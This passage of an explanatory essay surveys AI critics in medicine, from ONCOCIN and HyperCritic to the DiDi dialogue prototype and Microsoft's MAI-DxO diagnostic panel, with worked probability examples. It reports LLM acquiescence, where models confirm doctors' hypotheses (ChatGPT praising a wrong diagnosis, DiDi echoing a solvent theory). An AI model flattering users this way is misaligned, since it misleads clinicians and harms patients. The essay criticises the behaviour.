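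### Critics for cancer care, general practice and blood tests

At Stanford, Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983) adapted their system, ONCOCIN, to critique doctors' treatment plans. It had originally recommended chemotherapy according to the protocols of clinical trials, and doctors were annoyed at having to override it whenever they wanted even a slightly different treatment. In the adapted version, doctors could enter their own plan. The program worked out its own plan in the background and compared the two. It explained only the differences that mattered clinically, which was an early attempt to limit how often a critic interrupts.

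Entering a plan also takes time. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, a program that commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure. Van der Lei ruled out having the program ask the doctor questions, so it had to rely entirely on the electronic records that the practice already kept.

This saved the doctor work but made the critic's task harder. A doctor who reviews a colleague's treatment has to reconstruct what the colleague was trying to achieve, which van der Lei considered central to any critique. If the record shows only that a doctor stopped a drug, the reason might have been a side effect or a lack of benefit, and each would call for a different comment. Van der Lei also warned that information collected for one purpose can mislead when used for another. Diagnoses recorded for billing, for example, may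 reflect what an insurer pays for. To evaluate HyperCritic, van der Lei compared its comments with the majority opinion of doctors who had reviewed the records, a sensible standard where doctors disagree about the right treatment.

More recent programs of this kind check treatment against clinical guidelines. ASTI 3, which *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes, applies five guidelines on cardiovascular risk to doctors' prescriptions and explains in writing why a treatment is not recommended. In *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, two diabetes experts assessed 172 comments from DiscovErr, a critic for diabetes care. Both experts considered 89% of the comments important, and one considered another 8% important. DiscovErr also found a larger share of the problems than the experts did. These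 figures suggest that a critic can produce comments worth reading, at least where there is a guideline to apply, but they do not show whether doctors who read the comments would have treated anyone differently.

A controlled test of this approach comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, medical technologists may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. They test the blood against a panel of cells with known surface markers and rule antibodies out based on which cells react. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave one group of technologists a program that critiqued their work as they solved such cases, and gave another group no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misidentified significantly fewer antibodies (p < 0.000005).

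This is strong evidence that a critic can reduce experts' errors, but the p-value does not measure the size of the reduction. The comparison also does not show whether the critic did better than a program that simply gave the answer would have. And antibody identification suits a critic unusually well. It has a right answer and proceeds in small steps, so a program can catch a mistaken step without understanding the technologist's intentions.

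### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller made a related proposal in 2023, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Decision-support systems usually recommend an option and explain why. Miller argued that this leads people to rely on the AI too much or too little, because the explanation is about the machine's choice and does little to help them think through their own. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the expert considers one or more hypotheses, and the AI provides evidence for and against each without recommending any.

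One way to calculate such evidence uses a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*,

weight = log₂ [ P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e* given not *h*) ].

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Each point doubles or halves the odds. The following table applies this to the hypothesis that the man with the painful foot has neuropathy, using invented percentages.

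| Finding | Patients with neuropathy who have it | Patients with other causes of foot pain who have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning pain and numbness | 80% | 40% | +1 |
| Pulses seem intact | 90% | 45% | +1 |
| Pain in one foot only | 10% | 80% | −3 |
| History of stroke | 10% | 20% | −1 |

If the findings are independent of each other once the diagnosis is known, their weights can be added, which here gives −2. A doctor who began 80% sure of neuropathy (odds of 4 to 1) should now be 50% sure. An evaluative system would show the doctor the rows and leave the conclusion open. This has an advantage over a bare recommendation because the doctor may know something about a row that the AI does not. For example, a doctor who remembers checking the pulses in a hurry could ignore that row, and the probability of neuropathy would fall to about 33%.

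Le, Miller and colleagues later tested a system based on this measure. People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation, and relied on the AI less. They were also slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right.

An AI that gives no recommendation can still influence the expert, because it chooses which findings to list and how much weight to give each one. If it left out the row about the single painful foot, the remaining weights would add up to +1 and the doctor would become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

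### The Dialogic Reasoning Framework

LLMs let an AI critic discuss a plan in ordinary language, but they also tend to agree with their users. In *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*, Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026) call this the "acquiescence problem". They argue that ordinary LLMs reinforce anchoring and premature closure by confirming doctors' hypotheses when they should challenge them. They cite interviews in which philosophers described LLMs as "boring", "cowardly" and "servile" partners for critical thinking.

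Guiducci and colleagues also cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The trial supports the case for an AI critic less than it appears to, because by Guiducci and colleagues' own account, the doctors often ignored GPT-4's suggestions when these contradicted their existing opinions. This suggests that GPT-4 was already disagreeing with them. A more persistent critic might persuade such doctors, or they might ignore it too.

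The Dialogic Reasoning Framework gives an LLM three roles. The Framework Coach takes the doctor through the facts, then the hypotheses, then ways to test them. The Socratic Guide asks questions that make the doctor explain the reasoning behind a diagnosis, and is not supposed to provide information. The Red Team Partner challenges the diagnosis with contradictory evidence or a plausible alternative.

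Guiducci and colleagues built a prototype called DiDi, short for Diagnostic Dialogue, on GPT-4o. A consultation with it goes roughly as follows.

1. DiDi processes the patient's documents, including notes and laboratory reports.
2. It asks the doctor for a working diagnosis, a confidence rating from 1 to 10, and the findings that support the diagnosis.
3. A classifier sorts the doctor's reply. A firm conclusion activates the Red Team Partner, an expression of uncertainty activates the Coach, and a request for analysis activates the Socratic Guide.
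4. DiDi retrieves the three most relevant passages from its document collection, which also contains hospital protocols and recent guidelines, and uses them in its response.
5. The doctor answers, adds information or revises the diagnosis, and the cycle continues.

Guiducci and colleagues intend the retrieved passages to give the AI a "license to challenge". They reject the idea of a medical AI with its own opinions, partly because nobody could audit those opinions. DiDi is supposed to disagree by citing a finding or guideline that the doctor can look up. This is a reasonable answer to Nemeth's objection, because a contradiction in the patient's file is real even if the critic is playing a role.

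In a pilot of DiDi at a surgical centre in Arezzo, Italy, one patient had a large haematoma (a collection of blood) at the site of a surgical wound. The doctor was 10 out of 10 confident that an injury at home had caused it, and ChatGPT called the diagnosis "very solid". DiDi asked how such an injury would explain such severe bleeding and the signs of arterial bleeding on the scan. It also pointed out that surgeons had removed metal hardware from the site about 20 days earlier, and that the patient was taking aspirin.

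DiDi's questions were clearly more useful than ChatGPT's praise, but the comparison did not test whether the doctor was wrong. It mostly shows that a model will object when told to, because the researchers had instructed DiDi to challenge confident diagnoses and used ChatGPT as a standard chatbot.

In a longer case, a doctor suspected that a 79-year-old patient with unexplained paralysis and incontinence had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The doctor's confidence was 6 out of 10. DiDi asked whether any other neurological signs, such as altered reflexes, made this diagnosis more or less likely. The question prompted the doctor to report complete paralysis of the left leg and a positive Babinski sign, a foot reflex that indicates damage to the brain or spinal cord. DiDi pointed out that neither finding fits typical Guillain-Barré, which usually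 causes weakness that spreads upwards, and that they suggested a problem in the central nervous system.

Spinal fluid tests later showed inflammation. The doctor mentioned that the patient had long worked as a mechanic and asked whether the two could be connected. DiDi replied that the literature "confirms a strong correlation" between solvents and this kind of nerve damage, and that the patient's job supported a toxic cause. Guiducci and colleagues present this as a "Eureka" moment for the Red Team Partner, but it looks more like acquiescence, because DiDi found support for the doctor's explanation without asking how much exposure the patient had had or what else could explain the inflammation.

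The pilot tested whether the system could work and whether it led clinicians to reflect on their reasoning, but it did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose a few complex, ambiguous cases, and the clinicians were senior. The ethics statement describes the study as retrospective, with no intervention in patient care. Until there is a randomised trial, the case for DiDi depends on a handful of conversations. Guiducci and colleagues plan a trial that would compare the accuracy of clinicians with and without DiDi, and record how long they take to reach a diagnosis and how often they engage with a challenge instead of dismissing it.

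### Errors in how the expert sees the problem

A critic that starts from the expert's plan may also rely on the expert's view of the problem. ATTENDING could suggest regional anaesthesia to a doctor who had planned a general anaesthetic, but it relied on the doctor's description of the patient. If the doctor forgot to enter the asthma, the program had no basis for criticising the use of thiopental. Reading the medical record directly helps only if somebody has recorded the important fact. For the man with the painful foot, a critic could have pointed out that the record contained no full examination of the leg, but it could not have determined what an examination would have found.

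The expert may also be pursuing the wrong goal. Perry Miller's later program, VQ-ATTENDING, which critiqued mechanical ventilator settings, partly addressed this by inferring the patient's treatment goals before commenting on the doctor's plan. Rennels and Miller give the example of a patient with raised pressure inside the skull and dangerously low blood oxygen. The doctor proposed to leave the oxygen supply at 60% and slightly increase the pressure the ventilator maintains in the lungs. The program prioritised adequate oxygen over avoiding the risks of too much oxygen or too much pressure. It suggested trying 100% oxygen until the patient was stable, and pointed out that the extra lung pressure could make the pressure in the skull worse.

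Rennels and Miller then suggest that if the doctor's goals differ from those the program treats as appropriate, it could critique the goals as well as the settings. Similarly, Mason intended the counterplan in business planning to make managers reconsider their assumptions. For the man with the foot pain, a critic limited to the plan might have commented on the referral to podiatry, perhaps suggesting an earlier appointment, while one that examined assumptions would have challenged the doctor's certainty that the problem was in the nerves.

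LLMs cover a much wider range than a network of anaesthetic plans and can raise possibilities that no programmer listed in advance. But they can also be swayed by the expert's view, as DiDi was when the doctor brought up the patient's job, and as GPT-4o sometimes was in Chappidi and colleagues' radiology test. This weakness is hard to prevent through design because a critiquing AI always receives the expert's opinion before it comments.

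### The cost of false alarms

Every objection takes time to consider, including the mistaken ones. Suppose that an AI critic objects to 80% of wrong plans and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 plans by doctors who are right 75% of the time, it would object to 200 wrong plans and 75 right ones, so nearly three quarters of its objections would be justified. Out of 1,000 plans by doctors who are right 95% of the time, it would object to 40 wrong plans and 95 right ones. About 70% of its objections would then be false alarms, even though its error rates are the same. These doctors could reasonably start to skim its objections, and would then be likely to miss some of the 40 justified ones.

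If a critic objected to every plan by the stronger doctors, only 5% of its objections would be justified. DiDi comes close to this by sending every firm conclusion to the Red Team Partner. Guiducci and colleagues accept that routine diagnoses probably don't need this much discussion, and they intend the system for uncertain cases. But the doctor has to recognise that a case is uncertain, and the doctor who diagnosed neuropathy did not. DiDi also takes 5 to 10 seconds to produce each response, which Guiducci and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem in an emergency department.

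People can also dislike tools that make them think harder, even when the tools help. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose using LLMs as devil's advocates against the explanations that other AI systems give for their outputs. They have not tested this, but they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer. These designs helped people decide correctly when the AI was wrong, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Doctors who dislike a critic are likely to stop using it if they have the choice.

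The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to have the critic object less often. The adapted ONCOCIN explained only the differences that mattered clinically, and an LLM tool in Kenyan clinics comments only when it detects a problem. But a higher threshold for objecting also lets more errors through, so the right level depends on how much harm an error would do. Two minutes spent on an unnecessary question matters far less than a lost leg, but two minutes for every patient with a sore foot would soon use up much of a doctor's day.

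## The case for separate judgements before discussion

Separate judgements are meant to stop the AI from adopting the mistake it is supposed to find. If only one answer can be right and the doctor and the AI give different ones, at least one of them is wrong, and they have a specific disagreement to discuss. But they won't disagree if one has copied the other's mistake, so the method depends on the two judgements being independent.

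### Errors that produce no disagreement

Suppose an expert and an AI each answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29% of cases.

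Suppose the AI sees the expert's answer first and repeats it in half the cases. In that half, both are wrong whenever the expert is, which is 20% of the time. In the other half, both are still wrong 3% of the time, so they are both wrong in 11.5% of cases overall.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent answers | AI copies the expert half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 740 |
| Expert wrong, AI right | 170 | 85 |
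| Expert right, AI wrong | 120 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 115 |
| Disagreements | 290 | 145 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 13.5% |

The copying would be hard to notice because the AI's accuracy falls only from 85% to 82.5%. The arrangement may even seem to be working better, since the two agree more often and the expert faces half as many mistaken challenges. But disagreements expose only 85 of the expert's 200 errors, down from 170.

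Half is a deliberately large share. If the AI copied the expert only 6% of the time, as GPT-4o did in Chappidi and colleagues' radiology test, the shared errors would rise from 3% to about 4%. Errors are also easier to catch on questions with more than two possible answers, because two independent mistakes will often differ, and the disagreement will show that something is wrong even though neither party is right.

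### How independent the errors are in practice

Answering separately prevents people and AIs from copying each other, but they can still fail on the same cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared human raters with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. On a scale from 0 (errors are unrelated) to 1 (both always fail together), the overlap in errors was 0.41 between humans and AIs and 0.60 between two AIs from different companies.

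If the errors in the example were correlated at 0.41, the expert and the AI would both be wrong in about 8.9% of cases even without any copying, which is most of the way from 3% to 11.5%. The raters were paid online workers, so the correlation for doctors could be quite different, but full independence is clearly unrealistic.

Shi and colleagues also found a reason to ask for the human's answer first. Raters who saw three candidate answers from an AI before giving their own were about as accurate overall as unassisted raters (61.7% compared with 62.5%). On the questions that the AI got wrong, however, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. They were less able to correct the AI's errors, and correcting those errors is the main reason to have a second judge. The comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

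Breast screening uses a version of this method with only human readers. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 screens in which the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second readers therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, with six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

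In some centres the second reader can see what the first one decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England and found that second readers who could see the first decision were more likely to recall a woman whom the first reader had recalled. When both readers recall a woman, her case does not go to a third reader. But hiding the first decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. It mainly reduced unnecessary recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. The evidence for having a second opinion is therefore good, but the evidence that it must be independent is weaker.

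### Finding out who is wrong

A disagreement doesn't show which party made the mistake. Shi and colleagues tried to resolve disagreements automatically, for example by taking the more confident answer. A perfect rule would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than the better of the two sources, but the rules they tested scored 0.3 points lower on average.

Pooling the answers has worked better in medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined separate diagnoses by physicians and five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. They scored each diagnosis by its rank on its source's list and by that source's past accuracy. Mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, individual LLMs, and groups of only physicians or only LLMs. When an LLM's list left out the correct diagnosis, a physician named it 30% to 38%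 of the time, depending on the LLM. The LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that a physician would catch.

That study involved no discussion, so it leaves open what discussion adds. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students and GPT-4 Turbo each answered 50 paediatrics questions alone. The students then chose which questions to discuss with the model, and both answered again. Across the 562 discussions analysed, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.7% for the partner who had started out more accurate, usually the model, and from 52.6% to 81.5% for the other partner.

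The stronger partner's gain can't have come from deferring to somebody better. Sheffer and colleagues trace it to differences in confidence. On the fifth of questions where the stronger partner was least confident, it was right only 24.5% of the time, while the weaker partner was right 67.0% of the time. In hindsight, switching to the weaker partner's answer on those questions would have gained 8 points, about 2 more than the discussions did.

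The study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of seeing another answer. In 774 cases, students saw the model's answer without a proper discussion, and their accuracy still rose from 76.7% to 90.8%, although these questions were easier. Confidence can also mislead. In one published exchange, the model was wrong but completely consistent in its answer, and the student gave up the correct answer and became more confident.

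### Human-AI Deliberation

A doctor and an AI may agree on nearly everything and still reach different conclusions. If they argue only about the conclusion, they could miss the one point on which they differ. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for finding that point and tests it on graduate admissions decisions.

1. The person goes through the applicant's profile and states how much each item, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the chance of admission. Only after submitting these figures does the person see the AI's figures.
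2. The system compares the two sets and highlights any item on which they differ by more than 15 percentage points. If the AI puts an applicant's grades at +13 and the person puts them at −5, the system marks grades as a conflict.
3. The person and the AI argue about these items, or any others the person wants to raise. The AI can cite facts from its data, such as how the applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.
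4. Either side may revise its figures, and the person makes the final decision.

Two programs share the AI's part. A small statistical model makes the predictions, and an LLM (GPT-3.5) handles the conversation. The LLM also grades the person's argument from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, evidence and logic. If *S* is this grade and *U* is the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1, then

AI's new figure = [(1 − *U*) × AI's old figure + *S* × person's figure] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

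If the AI's uncertainty about the grades is 0.4, a fairly good argument, graded 0.6, moves the AI's figure from +13 to +4. A poor one, graded 0.2, moves it only to +8.5. The formula never moves the AI away from the person's figure, and even a completely certain AI moves halfway towards it if the person's argument gets full marks. Someone who argues well for a wrong answer could therefore persuade the AI to abandon a correct one. Ma and colleagues ask who would be responsible if that happened. This risk is a good reason to keep the AI's first answer on record.

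The researchers randomly split 100 synthetic applicant profiles into 70 for training the statistical model and 30 for testing it. The model was correct on 80% of the test profiles, but the researchers picked four difficult ones on which it did no better than chance. The 153 participants had all been admitted to a US graduate programme, though none served on an admissions committee. One group deliberated with the AI. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then decided. A third worked alone.

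| | Deliberation | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Went against the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The differences in the first two rows and the last are statistically significant. Deliberation did not significantly beat working alone, which took a median of 23 seconds. But it helped people notice the model's bias in favour of American applicants over Asian ones, which 15 of the 48 people who deliberated identified.

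People in both groups with an AI recorded their own predictions first, so the experiment tests what discussion adds to separate judgements, not whether separating them helps. People who deliberated barely moved towards the AI's predictions. That was sensible because the AI was poor, but the same stubbornness would hurt accuracy with a good one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to a more accurate AI. They also note that deliberation gave people facts about the data that the other group never saw, which may account for part of the gain.

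### Recording the argument

In a long conversation, it is hard to keep track of which objections have been answered. Formal argumentation helps by representing the discussion as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, a format that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. One can then find which arguments survive by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating the process without the rejected ones.

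Suppose a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking a lung artery, and the AI has separately concluded that the patient has pneumonia. The AI points to a normal result on a D-dimer, a blood test that usually detects the breakdown of clots. The doctor replies that the probability of a clot was high before the test, partly because the patient's leg is swollen, so a normal result can't rule one out. The AI then finds in the records that the swelling comes from an old injury.

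| Argument | What it attacks | After the AI's first objection | After the doctor's reply | After the AI's second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Nothing | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Normal D-dimer | Pulmonary embolism | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| The prior probability was high | Normal D-dimer | – | Accepted | Rejected |
| The swelling is from an old injury | The prior probability was high | – | – | Accepted |

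Anyone reading the table can see that the case now turns on the old injury, which the doctor can check by asking the patient.

"Accepted" means only that no objection is left standing, which is much weaker than "probably true". Suppose the probability of a clot was 60% before the test, and a normal result is a tenth as common in patients with a clot as in those without. A normal result then lowers the probability to about 13%. The doctor is right that the test hasn't ruled out a clot, but the patient probably doesn't have one. An untreated embolism kills more than 30% of patients, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), so a 13% chance easily justifies a scan. It would be better to argue about whether to order a scan than about whether the patient has a pulmonary embolism.

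Until recently, people had to write such arguments by hand. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses LLMs instead. One LLM proposes a treatment, and a second tests the proposal with standard questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects or alternatives. An unsatisfactory answer leads to a new argument that attacks the old one. When there are no new arguments, a conventional program works out which ones survive.

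In one example, an 18-year-old woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent migraines. The LLMs propose valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. There are two objections to valproic acid, one about liver damage and birth defects and the other about the tremor, which leaves propranolol and verapamil. A doctor would probably prefer propranolol because it also treats tremor, but a record of only objections has no obvious place for a point in a drug's favour.

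With GPT-4, the method answered 83.3% of a sample of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 67.8% when the model answered directly. Hong and colleagues also suggest that if no treatment survives, the LLMs have made a mistake. They found identifiable errors in 63% of such cases, so the warning is useful but far from reliable. To test whether the records were understandable, they had another LLM predict the decision from the record, with no clinicians involved. Its predictions were 91% accurate.

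In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose a process that involves the expert. An LLM drafts the arguments and links each one to its source text, so that the expert can spot inventions. A separate program calculates which arguments survive. The expert can add, remove or weaken any argument, and the program recalculates the result. If the AI recommends a drug and the doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it dangerous, the recommendation may change to an alternative. The doctor can see why it changed, unlike with a chatbot that just apologises and gives a new answer.

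This proposal has little evidence yet about how experts would use it. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors, and whether the process reduces or increases mental effort. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a related system for choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system builds general arguments for and against each treatment, which experts can correct for all patients at once. Its recommendations were competitive with those of other methods, but user studies are still to come.

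### Time, reading and false reassurance

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, deliberation took about 200 seconds longer per decision than reading a recommendation, which would add about 56 hours over 1,000 cases. Discussing only the disagreements, which make up 29% of cases in the example with independent answers, would cut the extra time to about 16 hours. The doctor's first judgement adds little time, since the doctor would have to make one anyway. But if only disagreements are discussed, nobody looks again at the cases where the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong. A hospital could estimate how many there are by reviewing a random sample of agreed cases.

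Another objection is that the expert has to read and understand a second complete opinion. Eleven of the 48 people who deliberated asked for shorter responses from the AI. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a lighter alternative with 21 people making investment decisions. Participants wrote out their reasoning, and the AI inserted comments into their text. This fitted their thinking better than a separate recommendation and led to slightly better decisions. However, the recommendations offered more new ideas and took less effort, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. As with any critique of the user's own plan, the AI's comments are also not independent of the user's reasoning.

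The most serious objection is that people can mistake an AI's agreement for new evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is 50% likely, and a test result raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI that has seen the same result also says 80%. If the doctor treats this as fresh evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, although nobody has learned anything new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, AI advice still helps such a doctor if the AI draws mostly on different information. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the doctor or the AI decide alone.

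Separate answers don't protect against this. If an AI had read in the notes that the man with the painful foot had intact pulses, it might well have diagnosed neuropathy without seeing the doctor's diagnosis. The remedy is to give the AI information that doesn't come from the doctor, such as the patient's own account or the original scan. Using several AIs helps less than it might seem. *CHORAL* (2026), which tested a system of several AI agents with clinicians, warns that agreement among agents built on the same model is not independent confirmation. One clinician's account also suggested that watching the agents deliberate can reassure even someone who hasn't examined what they said.

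Judging first may not keep the expert's final decision independent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while six other doctors used the AI throughout. The first group's final diagnoses matched the AI's more closely than the second group's did. The first group may have recognised good suggestions, and the groups were small and differed in seniority. A separate trial has tested whether doctors do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

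Judging first preserves a record of what the expert thought before the AI influenced them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a hospital system where an AI alerts radiologists to suspected pulmonary embolisms. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged cases in the first year but only 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. If they had entered their own reading before the alert appeared, the hospital could have seen whether their judgement had changed or only their willingness to disagree.

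## The case for keeping the expert out of the argument

The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study may have been making fewer mistakes when they began to reject fewer of the AI's alerts. If an AI is more accurate than the expert, most of the expert's objections are likely to be wrong, and acting on them makes decisions worse. Objections can still be useful, but other AIs can raise them, so on this view the expert should neither argue nor vote.

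### Overruling a better judge

In a test published in 2026, a Microsoft system diagnosed about 80% of emergency cases correctly and physicians about 47%. If their errors were independent, only the system would be right in 42.4% of cases, and only the physician in 9.4%. If the physician had the last word and overruled the system in a quarter of each group, accuracy would gain 2.35 points from corrected errors and lose 10.6 from new ones, falling from 80% to about 72%. To keep accuracy at 80%, the physician would have to overrule the system at about 4.5 times the rate when only the physician is right as when only the system is.

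The physician can still help, because someone who always knew whether to trust the physician or the AI would be right in 89.4% of cases. But it is hard to identify the 9.4% of cases in which only the physician is right, and Shi and colleagues' automatic rules failed at a similar task.

Experiments with real people also support leaving the expert out. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform the stronger party when that was the human and underperform it when that was the AI. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the loss. But if the pattern holds, the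 case for leaving the expert out gets stronger as AI improves.

Most of those experiments gave the human the final say, which is only one way to combine two opinions. Zöller and colleagues' pooled diagnoses and Sheffer and colleagues' discussions both improved on the stronger party. Both methods had some guide to whose answer deserved more weight, with past accuracy serving for the pooled diagnoses and confidence for the discussions. An expert who overrules an AI on instinct has no such guide. So a human and an AI together can do better than either alone, but giving the expert a veto is a poor way to achieve that.

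### Five doctors played by one model

In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, an AI raises the objections. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which a single LLM plays five doctors.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish the leading conditions |
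| Dr. Challenger | Acts as devil's advocate, looking for anchoring, contradictory evidence and tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent |

After each discussion the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

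Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that medical AI has typically received all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. Microsoft's test instead begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. A third LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Physicians took the same test by typing questions to the gatekeeper.

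In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the AI system MAI-DxO had solved up to 85% of cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series known for its difficulty, more than four times the rate of 21 physicians. The physicians were not allowed to look anything up, because they might have found the published cases online.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 gave physicians a fairer chance. The figures come from a Russian news report, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026). On 304 of the journal's cases, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 was right 83.2% of the time. Physicians scored 36.1% with reference works and the internet, and 22.3% without them. On a new set of 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

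These are large leads, but the physicians were generalists, hospital doctors and emergency doctors working alone. The hardest cases normally go to specialists or to a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The results therefore show that the AI is more accurate than a lone generalist, but the argument needs stronger evidence when the expert is a neurologist with a neurological case.

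### How much the roles contributed

GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt and no roles, solved 78.9% of the hard cases. The underlying model therefore accounted for 42.8 points of MAI-DxO's 47.1-point lead over the physicians with references, and the roles accounted for 4.3. The roles helped some other models much more, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the study.

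| Model, on the hard cases | Alone | With the five roles | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | almost 15 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the roles did worse than GPT-5 without them, so a developer choosing between a better model and a better debate would do well to choose the model.

Microsoft's researchers say that the gains shrink as models approach the maximum score. That doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower alone and gained over three times as much. Nori and colleagues had suggested that a simple prompt leaves models relying on habits from their general-purpose training, and that the roles can override those habits. This may be true of GPT-5.5, but nobody has shown it. On the emergency cases, the roles made little or no difference to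 either model, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with and without them. The roles seem to help only on puzzles where the first plausible answer is often wrong.

Assigning roles can help a panel find a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone misses, as one of the hard cases shows. The patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts that GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage, ordered a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, and suspected scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

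In the 2025 version, Microsoft's researchers read cases where the panel and the model alone had disagreed, and found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis, while the model alone seemed to stick to its first impression. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model alone settled on antibiotic poisoning and ordered a brain scan, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

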